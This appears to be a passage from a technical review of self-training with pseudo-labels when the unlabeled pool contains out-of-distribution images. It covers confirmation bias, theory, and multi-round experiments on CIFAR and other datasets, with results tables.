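For ID images, hard labels speed up the correction of errors where the labeled images have a strong influence, but they make other errors permanent. Suppose the true class is certain and the teacher picks the wrong one. After a round with hard labels, the student gives the true class a probability of $1-w$ and the wrong class $w$. If $w$ is below 0.5, the true class has the higher probability after that one round, so the next hard label is correct. If $w$ is above 0.5, the wrong class has the higher probability in every round, whereas soft labels would eventually have corrected the error.

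*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) gives an example of the second effect. In a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors, a model that always gives the more likely label increases the share of nurses when its outputs become training data, while a model that labels a random two-thirds of the examples as nurses keeps the share stable. Similarly, if every teapot in a group gets 0.7 for "cat", hard labels would make all of them cats.

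Experiments disagree about whether hard or soft labels work better. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier on nearly upright handwritten digits, then self-trained it on digits rotated further and further. It reached 83.8% accuracy with hard labels and 44.1% with soft ones. The recursion can't explain that gain because it treats each image separately, while a regularized network must fit all the new labels with one boundary. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) found that soft labels did better on ordinary photographs. Neither group had OOD images in the pool, so the disagreement concerns errors among known classes.

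Hard labels can also raise a model's confidence without changing its predictions. Kumar and colleagues show that an unregularized linear model can fit its own hard labels better by multiplying all of its weights by a large number. This increases its scores, so more ID and OOD images would pass a fixed threshold, although the model has learned nothing new about them. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) treats hard labels as a small modification to the loss, which is fair for one round, but the effect can be large over several.

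### Confirmation bias

Researchers usually call these repeated errors confirmation bias. Arazo and colleagues define it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. The network becomes more certain of its mistakes and then tends to resist change. Arazo and colleagues measured this certainty by computing how far the predicted probabilities were from uniform for every misclassified image. That distance grew sharply during training on CIFAR-10.

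They also tested two ways to reduce it. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels and so lowers confidence. The other was a minimum number of labeled images in each training batch. With 500 labeled images, the validation errors were:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.4% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% |
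| Mixup | 32.1% |
| Both | 13.7% |

The recursion roughly explains why the minimum helps. Without the minimum, only about one of the 100 images in a batch was labeled. That corresponds to $w=0.99$, at which an error takes 69 rounds to halve. With 16 labeled images, $w$ is 0.84 and the error halves in four rounds. For a teapot, however, $w$ is 1 no matter how many labeled cats, dogs and horses are in the batch. The experiment's pool had no OOD images, so its large improvement doesn't show that the same measures would correct labels on them.

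Confidence thresholds are another common defense. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes them as a way to reduce confirmation bias by excluding unreliable labels. But they can't exclude a wrong label that the model assigns with high confidence, such as the teapot's.

Starting each student from fresh weights doesn't remove the bias either. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) trained a new model from scratch in each round to outline structures in medical scans. The pseudo-labels improved quickly at first, then stalled at an overlap score of 76.4% to 76.7% with the correct outlines. The paper attributes this to errors that had become systematic and passed from model to model through the labels. The experiment involved no OOD images, but a teapot's label would pass from teacher to student in the same way.

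### How mistakes can multiply

With soft labels and $w=1$, a mistake persists but doesn't grow. The recursion leaves out the features of real self-training needed to explain why a later round might select more OOD images than an earlier one.

Generalization is probably the most important reason that later rounds do not undo the mistakes. Training a network to label one teapot a cat changes weights that it also uses for other teapots, so their "cat" scores tend to rise too. Some then pass the threshold and become training examples in the next round. Augustin and Hein describe a CIFAR-100 classifier that came to label cooked food as "crab", probably because some crabs in the labeled images lay on plates. They write that there is "no correction mechanism" to keep a student from learning such an association.

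Selection makes this process lopsided because ordinary self-training gives targets only to images above the confidence threshold. An OOD image below the threshold has no target, so its confidence can drift up. Once it is above the threshold, its target trains the student to keep it there. If the label is soft and only just above the threshold, small variations in training may still push the image back below it. A hard label makes this less likely because it sets the target well above the threshold.

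The base-rate formula shows how fast the damage could grow. In the earlier pool of one million images, 1% are ID, and the ID acceptance rate is 90%. Suppose the OOD acceptance rate $b$ doubles each round.

| Round | $b$ (assumed) | ID selected | OOD selected | ID share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 2 | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 3 | 4% | 9,000 | 39,600 | 19% |

The doubling is an assumption that no theorem predicts. Counts from Augustin and Hein allow a partial check. In their ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10, about 5.3 million of the pool's 79 million images passed the threshold in the first round, 9.5 million in the second and 8.3 million in the third. Only about 1% of the pool is ID, so most of these images must be OOD. The number nearly doubled once and then fell by 13%. Augustin and Hein set a new threshold in each round, so the counts aren't directly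 comparable. But the best threshold may differ from one round to the next, as Amini and colleagues note, so a fixed one wouldn't obviously be a fairer test.

Growing quotas add to the problem even if $b$ stays constant. Augustin and Hein allow up to 25,000 images per class in the first round, 50,000 in the second and 75,000 in the third. Their own method, which is much more selective, found fewer than 12,000 images of frogs in the pool. If the pool has 12,000 frogs, a rule that fills its quota with new images can reach a precision of at most 48% for "frog" in the first round, 24% in the second and 16% in the third. A threshold could prevent this by leaving the quota unfilled, but it didn't in their ordinary self-training, because 211,276 images passed the threshold for "frog" in the first round.

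### When self-training provably helps

Self-training often improves a classifier, so it must correct some mistakes. The theory of why it works relies on assumptions about the pool that are reasonable for ID images.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, base their explanation on neighbors. Two images are neighbors if small changes, such as the flips and crops used in training, can make them nearly coincide. A class has expansion factor $c$ if every sufficiently small set $S$ of its images has a neighborhood at least $c$ times as large:

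$$P_i(\text{neighborhood of }S)\ge c\,P_i(S)$$

Now let $S$ be the dogs that the teacher mislabeled. If $c$ is large, most of the neighborhood consists of dogs with correct labels. The student also learns to give neighbors the same label, so the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues prove that the best student satisfies

$$\text{Err(student)}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err(teacher)}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

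where $\mu$ bounds the share of images that small changes could carry into another class. The theorem requires $c>3$ and a teacher that mislabels less than a third of every class. In one of their examples $c$ is 6. If a teacher there has an error of 10% and $\mu$ is negligible, the student's error is at most 4%.

The theorem also makes the closed-world assumption, which OOD images break. It still doesn't apply if we count them as an extra class, because the teacher can't predict that class and mislabels all of it, far above the limit of one third. Unlike a mislabeled dog, a mislabeled teapot has no correctly labeled examples of its class around it, so the same pressure towards agreement could reinforce mistakes instead of correcting them. If most teapots have the label "cat", their neighbors will tend to get it too.

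The theorem doesn't imply that ID accuracy must suffer, though. If no OOD image is a neighbor of an ID image, and the network is flexible enough to treat the two groups separately, it can still use ID dog images to correct one another's labels. Far-OOD images might then make the selection worse with little effect on ID accuracy. Near-OOD images pose a greater risk to ID accuracy because wolf images can be neighbors of dog images.

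Kumar and colleagues study a pool that changes gradually. In their main example, a classifier sorts yearbook portraits by gender. After training on photographs from 1905 to 1935, it was about 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, compared with 84% when the classifier worked through the intervening decades in order. Each step was small enough for the teacher to label most of the new images correctly.

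Even here the guarantee is weak. Kumar and colleagues construct a gradually changing sequence in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distribution doesn't change, they prove that the loss grows at most linearly, to no more than $T+1$ times its original value after $T$ rounds. Both results assume that every example has a correct label and that, at each step, some classifier could get nearly all of them right. A teapot has no correct label when all the labels are animals, so no classifier can get it right.

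Their positive result also requires every image to move only a short distance between steps. To test what happens otherwise, they mixed a growing share of strongly rotated digits into a set of nearly upright ones, instead of rotating all the digits gradually. Self-training on this mixture gave 33.5% accuracy on the strongly rotated digits, compared with 33.0% for self-training on them directly and 87.9% for gradual rotation. An open-world pool is more like the mixture than the gradual rotation, and its out-of-distribution images may not have a correct label available, as the rotated digits did.

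Some theory also supports the threshold. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) proves that rejecting low-confidence examples helps when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians, although the rounds can still get stuck at a suboptimal solution. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls the justification for using a threshold on more realistic data heuristic. The Gaussian model also has no examples from outside the classes.

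### Convergence and stopping

Self-training can converge while its labels are still wrong, so a developer can't rely on unstable training to reveal the problem. Convergence means that further rounds no longer change the model, which can happen even if every new teacher labels the same teapot as a cat. *Reciprocal Learning* (Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer, 2024) proves that methods like self-training do converge if they remove data as well as add it, use probabilistic predictions, and either randomize their selection or smooth the selection rule, provided the loss also meets some conditions. Self-training with hard labels that always takes the most confident images doesn't meet these requirements, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

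*Keep It on a Leash* (2025) gives an error bound that depends on the pseudo-label error rate added up over all training steps. The favorable case is when the training set grows while the error rate falls or stays constant. In the doubling example above, the training set grows, but at least 52% of the selected labels are wrong in the first round, 69% in the second and 81% in the third.

Rodemann and Bailie (2025), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, assume nothing about the added data, and write that "we simply do not and will not know" whether its labels are correct. They bound how far the training set can have moved from the original labeled sample and use that distance to derive rules for when to stop. The resulting guarantee is robust but often loose, because it gets no tighter when the pseudo-labels happen to be correct.

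Later rounds can also do harm with no OOD images in the pool. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, analyze linear regression with more parameters than examples. Only the first model sees real labels, and every later one trains on fresh inputs labeled by its predecessor. Each refit removes noise that the first model picked up from its labels, but it also loses some of the signal. After $t$ rounds, the share of the signal that remains is

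$$\left(\frac{v}{v+\tau}\right)^{t+1}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the inputs along the direction that carries the signal, relative to other directions, and $\tau$ is the number of parameters per example minus one. With $v=25$ and two parameters per example, each fit keeps 96% of the signal, while the error inherited from noisy labels halves every round. The first few rounds therefore help. After ten, only 65% of the signal is left and there is almost no noise left to remove, so further rounds make the model worse. Real self-training keeps its labeled images, which should slow this loss. Still, a fall in accuracy over several rounds isn't enough on its own to show that OOD images caused it.

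## Experiments that repeat self-training over several rounds

Augustin and Hein ran the most direct test of repeated self-training on a pool of mostly unrelated images. They trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then ran three rounds of self-training with 79.1 million web images. After every round they measured the classifier's error on its own classes and how well its confidence separated ID from OOD images. Ordinary self-training made that separation worse in every round, for both datasets and both networks they tried, but its effect on the error was less consistent.

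### The pool and the three methods

The pool is 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32-pixel color images gathered by searching for 53,464 nouns. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of it, so the pool has many more images of the CIFAR classes. It also has copies of the CIFAR test images, so Augustin and Hein removed about 190,000 images to keep those copies out of training.

They compared three methods. Ordinary self-training uses only their precision threshold from held-out ID images. A variant adds their OOD threshold. Their OOD-aware scheme uses both thresholds and also trains the classifier to have low confidence on unselected images. All three calibrate the teacher before it labels images, so even the ordinary version has somewhat better soft labels than usual.

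Each method takes the most confident images in each class from those that pass, up to a quota. Over the three rounds, the quota is 5, 10 and then 15 times the number of labeled images. It grows from 25,000 to 75,000 for CIFAR-10, and from 2,250 to 4,500 to 6,750 for CIFAR-100. If too few images pass in a class, the method repeats them until the quota is full.

The first teachers learned from 5,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images per class, which made them far more accurate than the first teachers in most semi-supervised experiments. Low initial accuracy therefore can't explain the later results. ResNet50 began each round with fresh weights. PyramidNet272 is larger and takes a lot of compute to train, so each of its students continued from its teacher's weights.

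### Error and OOD detection by round

Each cell below gives the test error and then the OOD-detection AUROC, both in percent. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC is an average over five sets of OOD images: CIFAR-100, house numbers, indoor scenes, flowers and food. The OOD-aware scheme starts with a different teacher, which has already learned to give low confidence on the pool.

| CIFAR-10 | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
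|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 3.89 / 92.74 | 3.14 / 89.39 | 3.20 / 83.73 | 3.54 / 75.93 |
| ResNet50, OOD threshold | 3.89 / 92.74 | 3.18 / 90.35 | 3.04 / 84.14 | 3.07 / 85.71 |
| ResNet50, OOD-aware | 3.19 / 98.95 | 2.15 / 99.20 | 2.01 / 99.16 | 1.88 / 98.98 |
| PyramidNet, ordinary | 1.51 / 95.43 | 1.76 / 92.49 | 2.08 / 90.07 | 2.58 / 87.10 |
| PyramidNet, OOD threshold | 1.51 / 95.43 | 1.87 / 92.51 | 1.86 / 91.51 | 1.95 / 91.55 |
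| PyramidNet, OOD-aware | 1.72 / 99.30 | 1.41 / 99.43 | 1.31 / 99.44 | 1.43 / 99.38 |

With ResNet50, ordinary self-training lowered the error in the first round, but the error then rose by about half that amount. After three rounds, the classifier still made fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 than its first teacher. Over the same rounds, the chance that a random OOD image gets higher confidence than a random ID image rose from 7% to 24%. A developer who checked only the test error would have concluded that self-training had worked, a mistake Augustin and Hein warn about.

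The late rise in ResNet50's error, from 3.14% to 3.54%, is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to 40 more mistakes on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which chance could plausibly produce, and the results include no measure of variation between repeated runs. The fall in AUROC is much too large for chance to explain, as is the rise in PyramidNet's error, which began in the first round and reached 107 additional mistakes by the third.

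Augustin and Hein suggest that PyramidNet was more vulnerable because its error was already below 2%, so only a very accurate selection of images could improve it. Continuing from the teacher's weights does not seem to explain the result on its own, because the OOD-aware PyramidNet did that too and its error fell.

| CIFAR-100 | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 19.31 / 82.91 | 17.56 / 81.20 | 17.54 / 76.68 | 18.40 / 74.83 |
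| ResNet50, OOD threshold | 19.31 / 82.91 | 17.97 / 81.36 | 17.84 / 77.57 | 18.76 / 73.74 |
| ResNet50, OOD-aware | 20.02 / 91.76 | 15.91 / 93.42 | 15.38 / 93.28 | 14.86 / 92.49 |
| PyramidNet, ordinary | 11.93 / 84.93 | 12.29 / 80.43 | 13.30 / 78.14 | 14.74 / 76.96 |
| PyramidNet, OOD threshold | 11.93 / 84.93 | 12.47 / 80.97 | 13.39 / 78.88 | 14.51 / 76.55 |
| PyramidNet, OOD-aware | 12.40 / 95.16 | 11.17 / 94.91 | 11.34 / 94.76 | 11.71 / 94.45 |

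The pattern on CIFAR-100 is much the same. With ordinary self-training, ResNet50 had a lower error than its first teacher after every round, by almost two points in the best round. Only PyramidNet didn't improve on its first teacher, although Augustin and Hein summarize these results by writing that ordinary self-training didn't improve on the first classifier.

The OOD threshold raised ResNet50's final AUROC by almost ten points on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference on CIFAR-100. The OOD-aware scheme kept its AUROC nearly steady, although PyramidNet's error still rose slightly after its best round on both datasets.

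The classifiers also became worse at recognizing the CIFAR-10 classes, at least on distorted images, where the damage is easier to see. Augustin and Hein tested them on copies of the test images with noise, blur and similar defects. Over three rounds of ordinary self-training, PyramidNet's error on these copies rose from 12.2% to 21.1%. ResNet50's fell from 17.0% to 16.4% in the first round, then rose to 19.0%.

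### How many images passed

An appendix lists how many pool images exceeded the threshold in each CIFAR-10 class. The table shows the total over the ten classes and, with the quota applied to each class, how many different images the method could train on.

| Method | Count | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Above threshold | 5.25 million | 9.54 million | 8.33 million |
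| Ordinary | Within quota | 0.24 million | 0.50 million | 0.75 million |
| OOD threshold | Above threshold | 0.53 million | 0.34 million | 0.31 million |
| OOD threshold | Within quota | 0.21 million | 0.31 million | 0.30 million |
| OOD-aware | Above threshold | 0.90 million | 0.99 million | 0.96 million |
| OOD-aware | Within quota | 0.22 million | 0.40 million | 0.55 million |

With 100 unrelated images for each related one, the pool has roughly 0.8 million related images. Even if all of them passed the ordinary threshold in the first round, about 4.4 million unrelated images also passed. The OOD acceptance rate was therefore at least 6% in the first round, 11% in the second and 10% in the third. The 100 to 1 ratio is approximate, but even if the pool had twice as many related images, most of the images above the ordinary threshold would still be unrelated.

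These counts also show that held-out ID images can be a misleading guide to label precision in the pool. The ordinary threshold had a target precision of 99.8%, but in the first round at most about 15% of the pool labels above it could have been correct.

However, ordinary self-training trained on only the most confident 4% to 9% of the images that passed, and a larger share of those may have been related. The pool held 0.8 million related images, which could in principle have filled the third round's total quota of 0.75 million if every class had enough, but several classes didn't, particularly frogs and deer. The counts therefore show that the threshold failed, but they don't give the precision of the training set.

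With the OOD threshold, fewer images passed in each round, yet the selection got worse. This is probably because Augustin and Hein recompute the threshold from the held-out OOD images for each new teacher. If a teacher's confidence on OOD images rises in general, the threshold rises too and excludes images of the known classes. The number of images accepted as cars went from 110,000 to 21,000 and then to 42,000, while the OOD-aware scheme accepted more than 330,000 in every round. Augustin and Hein similarly conclude from CIFAR-100 that an OOD threshold is useful only when the teacher ranks images reliably.

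The OOD-aware counts stay slightly above the estimated supply, so either some unrelated images passed or the estimate is a little low. Cars make up more than a third of the counted images in each round.

### What the classifiers selected

Augustin and Hein also showed random samples of the selected images. On CIFAR-10, the first teacher in ordinary self-training already picked many unrelated images, and its students picked them more systematically, labeling flags "plane", faces "dog" and portraits of people "horse". With the OOD threshold, the first selection was better, but later classifiers labeled plates "cat", chemical structures "deer" and people "dog".

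Nearly all pictures of people ended up in two classes. If the classifier's mistakes had been independent, OOD images of one kind would have spread over many classes, and their labels would have partly cancelled out. Instead, the next student had many examples of the same wrong rule, as expected from the argument about generalization for a group of OOD images that look alike.

On CIFAR-100 the decline came later. Both methods selected mostly suitable images in the first round. More unrelated images appeared in the second, and by the third the selection had failed for most classes. The errors included cooked food under "crab", text under "raccoon" and graphics under "clock". Augustin and Hein attribute the good first-round results to the small quota of 2,250 images per class. The total of 225,000 was almost the same as for CIFAR-10, but only the highest-ranked images were selected for each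 class.

The evidence on selection quality is mostly visual. The paper's most striking comparison shows only images that one method chose and the other didn't, which exaggerates the contrast. An appendix shows samples without that restriction, and the same kinds of errors appear there. For CIFAR-100, the appendix shows four images per class in each round, which is enough to recognize a collapse but too few to estimate precision for a single class. Nobody labeled the selected images, so the study doesn't measure selection precision for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

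The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. At that size, a face and a dog's head differ in fewer details than in an ordinary photograph, so the confusion may be worse than it would be at higher resolution. Repeating the experiment exactly would be difficult because the pool's creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive images in it.

With the OOD threshold, ResNet50 finished with a test error of 3.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.89% for its first teacher, although most of the images it selected were unrelated to their labels. Augustin and Hein call this surprising. One possible explanation is that a flexible network can learn to label people as "dog" without changing how it classifies actual dogs, which the expansion theory allows when no OOD image is a neighbor of an ID image. The related images in the selection could then still help. However, PyramidNet got worse under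 the same treatment, so the improvement isn't reliable.

### A test with labeled digits

In one experiment, Augustin and Hein did know where the selected images came from. They trained a classifier on 73,257 labeled house-number digits from SVHN, which has another 531,000 labeled digits. They set aside 10,000 of these for validation and mixed the other 521,000 into the web pool without their labels, so known digits made up 0.65% of the pool.

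They used only the OOD-aware scheme on this mixed pool. For comparison, they ran self-training on the 521,000 digits alone, with no web images.

| | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, OOD-aware scheme with mixed pool | 1.94% | 1.55% | 1.46% | 1.36% |
| Share of selected images from outside SVHN | | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Error, self-training with digits only | 2.03% | 1.54% | 1.53% | 1.52% |

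The mixed pool did no visible harm. The classifier trained with it had a slightly lower error than the one trained with only digits, and was not far behind a classifier trained on the true labels of all the digits, which had an error of 1.24%. The scheme selected 502,000 of the 521,000 hidden digits. If that figure is for the third round, it also selected about 31,000 web images, or 0.04% of those available. When 99% of the pool is unrelated, keeping the selection clean requires an OOD acceptance rate that low.

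Even so, the share from outside SVHN grew almost fifteenfold while the teacher was getting more accurate. The growing quota probably explains much of the increase, because it allows 250,000 images in the first round, less than half of the available digits, but 750,000 in the third, more than all of them.

The share from outside SVHN also overstates the number of mistakes. Many of the web images the scheme selected show digits, or shapes typical of digits, so some had correct labels. The experiment doesn't measure how ordinary self-training would have done with web images in the pool, because Augustin and Hein ran it only on the pool without them.

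### A worse teacher or a larger quota

In the main experiment, both the teacher and the quota change from round to round. If a later selection contains more OOD images, the teacher may have become more confident about them, or the larger quota may reach further down a ranking that is no worse than before. The labeled images also lose influence, falling from one in six training examples in the first round to one in eleven in the second and one in sixteen in the third.

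The first round is the easiest to interpret because no earlier round has affected the teacher and the quota is at its smallest. AUROC still fell by 1.6 to 4.5 points in all eight runs without OOD-aware training, so one pass over the selected images was enough to make confidence less useful for detecting OOD images.

The number of images above the threshold also suggests that the teacher is a cause, because the quota doesn't affect that number. In ordinary self-training, it rose from 5.25 million with the first teacher to 9.54 million with its student. The student had trained on the smallest selection of the three. The new threshold could still account for part of the rise.

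The two causes are harder to separate in later rounds, but one comparison helps. With the OOD threshold on CIFAR-10, ResNet50 ran out of new images. It could use about 313,000 different images in the second round and 304,000 in the third, and filled the rest of the quota with repeats. Its AUROC, which had been falling, rose from 84.1% to 85.7%. On CIFAR-100, where most classes still had enough new images to fill the larger quota, AUROC fell by another four points. This suggests that much of the late damage came from adding more unrelated images rather than from the extra round itself, but the comparison can't settle the question because it uses single runs on different datasets.

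A proper test would compare three rounds of ordinary self-training at a fixed quota with a single round at triple the quota. Augustin and Hein ran part of this test for their OOD-aware scheme. They let the first teacher select up to 75,000 images per CIFAR-10 class, or 6,750 per CIFAR-100 class, and trained one student on them.

| | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
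|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, largest quota | 1.97% | 99.31% | 16.15% | 93.32% |
| Three rounds, growing quota | 1.88% | 98.98% | 14.86% | 92.49% |

At the same final quota, three rounds gave a lower error than one, and the difference was clear on CIFAR-100. Three rounds also gave a slightly lower AUROC. Repetition was worthwhile here because later teachers labeled the known classes better. Ordinary self-training probably would not benefit in the same way, because its later teachers rank OOD images much worse.

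*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar confound in experiments without images. Models label their own training problems, and the problems get larger in each round. On a task about the longest run in a sequence, the accuracy of labels that the model produced directly fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. Larger problems are harder, so a teacher that stayed equally good would also have made more mistakes. Growing difficulty doesn't make a decline inevitable, though, because accuracy stayed above 96% in every round when the model composed its labels from smaller parts and a filter checked them.

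### Decline without OOD images

Researchers noticed that repeated self-training can go wrong long before deep networks became the standard tool. In 2012, *Constrained Semi-Supervised Learning Using Attributes and Comparative Attributes*, by Shrivastava, Singh and Gupta, described the problem as semantic drift, in which newly added images stray from the original meaning of a class as errors accumulate. Its main example is an auditorium added to the training set as an amphitheater, which confuses two known classes. The researchers also observed that classifiers tend to make more mistakes in early rounds, when they have few examples. Their method therefore rescored the images it had already added, every five rounds from the fifteenth on, and dropped those with very low scores. Dropping them improved the classifiers, so later models could sometimes detect earlier mistakes. But an OOD image that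 the classifier has learned to label confidently would keep a high score and stay in the training set.

*Cooperative Learning with Visual Attributes* (2017) directly measured how many of the added labels were correct, on datasets of scenes, animals and household objects. Ordinary self-training drifted on these datasets. Two models that labeled images for each other, one using attributes such as color or shape, added correctly labeled images more often and kept improving. The larger experiment does not give the share of correct labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

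The clearest recent case of decline without OOD data comes from speech. In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) trained a speech generator to follow labels for emotion or for emphasized words. They kept the true labels for 0.5% to 20% of the recordings and let the model label the rest. The unlabeled recordings came from the same datasets, and their withheld labels were of the same kinds. The model labeled all of them in each round, without a confidence threshold or a growing quota.

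The effect of repeated rounds on the labels depended on how long the model trained between labelings. Sanders and colleagues tried 3, 10 and 50 passes over the data per round and measured the labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. With 1% of the emphasis labels and 50 passes, F1 fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. On emotion, 50 passes produced worse labels than the first model's at every amount of labeled data. Training with 10 passes was stable, and with 5% of the emotion labels it raised F1 from about 0.35 to over 0.45 in the first round. With 20% of the labels, repeated rounds did not help.

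The paper connects this to earlier findings that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize wrong labels later. A long round gives the model time to memorize its own errors, which then affect the next set of labels. The ResNet50 classifiers trained for 250 passes per round, so some of their late rise in error could have the same cause. But the OOD-aware ResNet50 trained for just as long and kept improving, so long training alone can't explain the difference between the two methods. It also wouldn't explain why the model labeled people as dogs.

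Repeated rounds can also make a detector miss more objects. In *Multimodal Urban Tree Detection from Satellite and Street-Level Imagery*, Kim and Moghimi (2026) trained a detector to find trees in street photographs, kept its detections above a confidence of 0.8 as new labels, and repeated this until the tenth round. Precision stayed between 0.83 and 0.87. Recall, the share of real trees that the detector finds, fell from 0.75 to 0.67, and F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.76. F1 was highest in the first round, before training included any pseudo-labels.

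False detections fell over the same period, from 469 to 369, which is the opposite of what happened with the web images. This is probably because detectors treat everything without a label as background. When a half-hidden tree scored below 0.8, the next model was trained to treat that spot as containing no tree. An ordinary image classifier has no background class, and ordinary self-training ignores anything below the threshold, so the classifier gets no similar training to reject unfamiliar objects.

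However, Kim and Moghimi found the same kinds of non-tree objects among the most confident false detections in all ten rounds. These mistakes persisted because each confident error became a label for the next model. When people checked the detector's uncertain predictions instead, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.89 over ten rounds, so the number of rounds wasn't the problem in itself.

Starting each round with fresh weights is a common precaution against drift. Curriculum labeling, one of the ranking schemes that end by accepting the whole pool, does this. Its developers credit the restarts and the gradual growth of the training set for its accuracy of 94.91% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and 68.87% on ImageNet with 10% of the labels. Every image in those benchmark pools belongs to a known class, so accepting them all does little harm.

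The CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet50, was retrained from scratch each round, but its AUROC still fell by almost 17 points because the selected web images and their labels carried errors into the next round. In *SemiSAM-O1*, which also restarted each round, the quality of the labels for medical scans leveled off instead of declining. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the labels' overlap with the correct outlines rose from 47.3% to 73.5%. The paper recommends stopping after two or three rounds because later rounds take computing time and add almost nothing.

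Other systems level off. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) applied repeated self-labeling to a model that handles images and text, and tested it on wildlife photographs. Accuracy was 70.06% with one round, 70.59% with two and 70.65% with three, and stayed between 70.50% and 70.60% with more. The model's confidence also rose between the first and second rounds, then hardly changed. Rising confidence did not indicate a problem here, whereas in the web-image experiment confidence rose while the "dog" class contained images of people.

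## Experiments that add a known share of out-of-distribution images

To control the share of OOD images, researchers mix a known number of them into a clean pool, train one model instead of running several rounds, and measure its accuracy on test images of the known classes. This gives them more control than self-training on a pool of web images, where nobody knows exactly which images belong to the known classes and several things change between rounds. Researchers repeat the experiment with other contamination ratios and compare the results with a supervised baseline, which is the same network trained on the labeled images alone. If accuracy falls below that baseline, ignoring the pool would have been better.

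### The 2018 experiment

Oliver and colleagues at Google Brain ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. Their motivating example was a developer who has a few photographs of each of ten people and adds a large collection of random faces, hardly any of which show those ten. They trained a classifier to recognize the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labeled images of each. The unlabeled images always came from four classes. They started with four of the six animal classes and replaced them with vehicle classes one at a time until only vehicles remained.

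Every method tested in "Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms" suffered from the mismatch, and some results were worse than the supervised baseline. The researchers tuned that baseline with 1,000 trials, as many as each semi-supervised method got. Its error on a standard CIFAR-10 test was 20.3%, compared with 34.9% for the baseline in an earlier paper. A weaker baseline would have hidden some of the harm. But the researchers didn't retune the methods for the mismatched pools, and they note that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

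The design also removes useful images as it adds OOD ones, because each vehicle class that enters the pool replaces an animal class. At the highest OOD share, the pool contains no ID images. Even the pool with the fewest OOD images lacks two of the six animal classes.

### Adding OOD images without removing ID images

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object mainly that earlier experiments kept the pool the same size, so adding out-of-distribution (OOD) images meant removing in-distribution (ID) ones. In a pool of 10,000 images, raising the contamination ratio from zero to 50% removes 5,000 ID images, which might lower accuracy on its own. They instead keep all the ID images and add OOD images to the pool.

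Only the enlarged-pool design can isolate the effect of the OOD images. It also helps a developer decide whether to add another batch of web images to a pool. The fixed-size design helps a developer compare two pools of the same size, and He and colleagues accept in an appendix that it has practical relevance.

Their main experiment uses the first five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) as the known classes, with 100 labels in total. They then add as many as 25,000 images from the other five classes. If the pool keeps all the remaining ID images, adding all 25,000 brings the contamination ratio to about 50%. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. It includes two methods not yet described here. SoftMatch gives uncertain images less weight instead of rejecting them, and MixMatch trains on blends of images and labels.

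| Method | No OOD images | 5,000 added | 12,500 added | 25,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| MixMatch | 73.1 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 60.7 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 63.5 | 44.0 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 51.4 | 36.5 |

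Correcting the design didn't make the harm go away. Of the ten ordinary methods tested, nine lost accuracy, and four ended below the baseline. The tenth stayed within half a point of the baseline throughout, so it had no gain to lose. (Methods built to resist OOD images had mixed results as well.)

The loss of ID images is a real confound, though. When He and colleagues held the number of OOD images constant and removed 80% of the ID images, FixMatch lost 5.5 points, FlexMatch 3.8 and plain pseudo-labeling 0.6. When they removed the rest, the three methods lost another 12.9, 9.2 and 1.6 points. The loss of ID images therefore matters most when almost none remain, as in the vehicles-only pool of 2018.

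That last pool had no ID images, so every pseudo-label was wrong, yet plain pseudo-labeling still reached 65.3%, 3.6 points above the supervised baseline. Perhaps the unrelated images helped the network learn general visual features. The baseline may also have been weaker than it could have been, though the extra tuning in 2018 was meant to rule that out.

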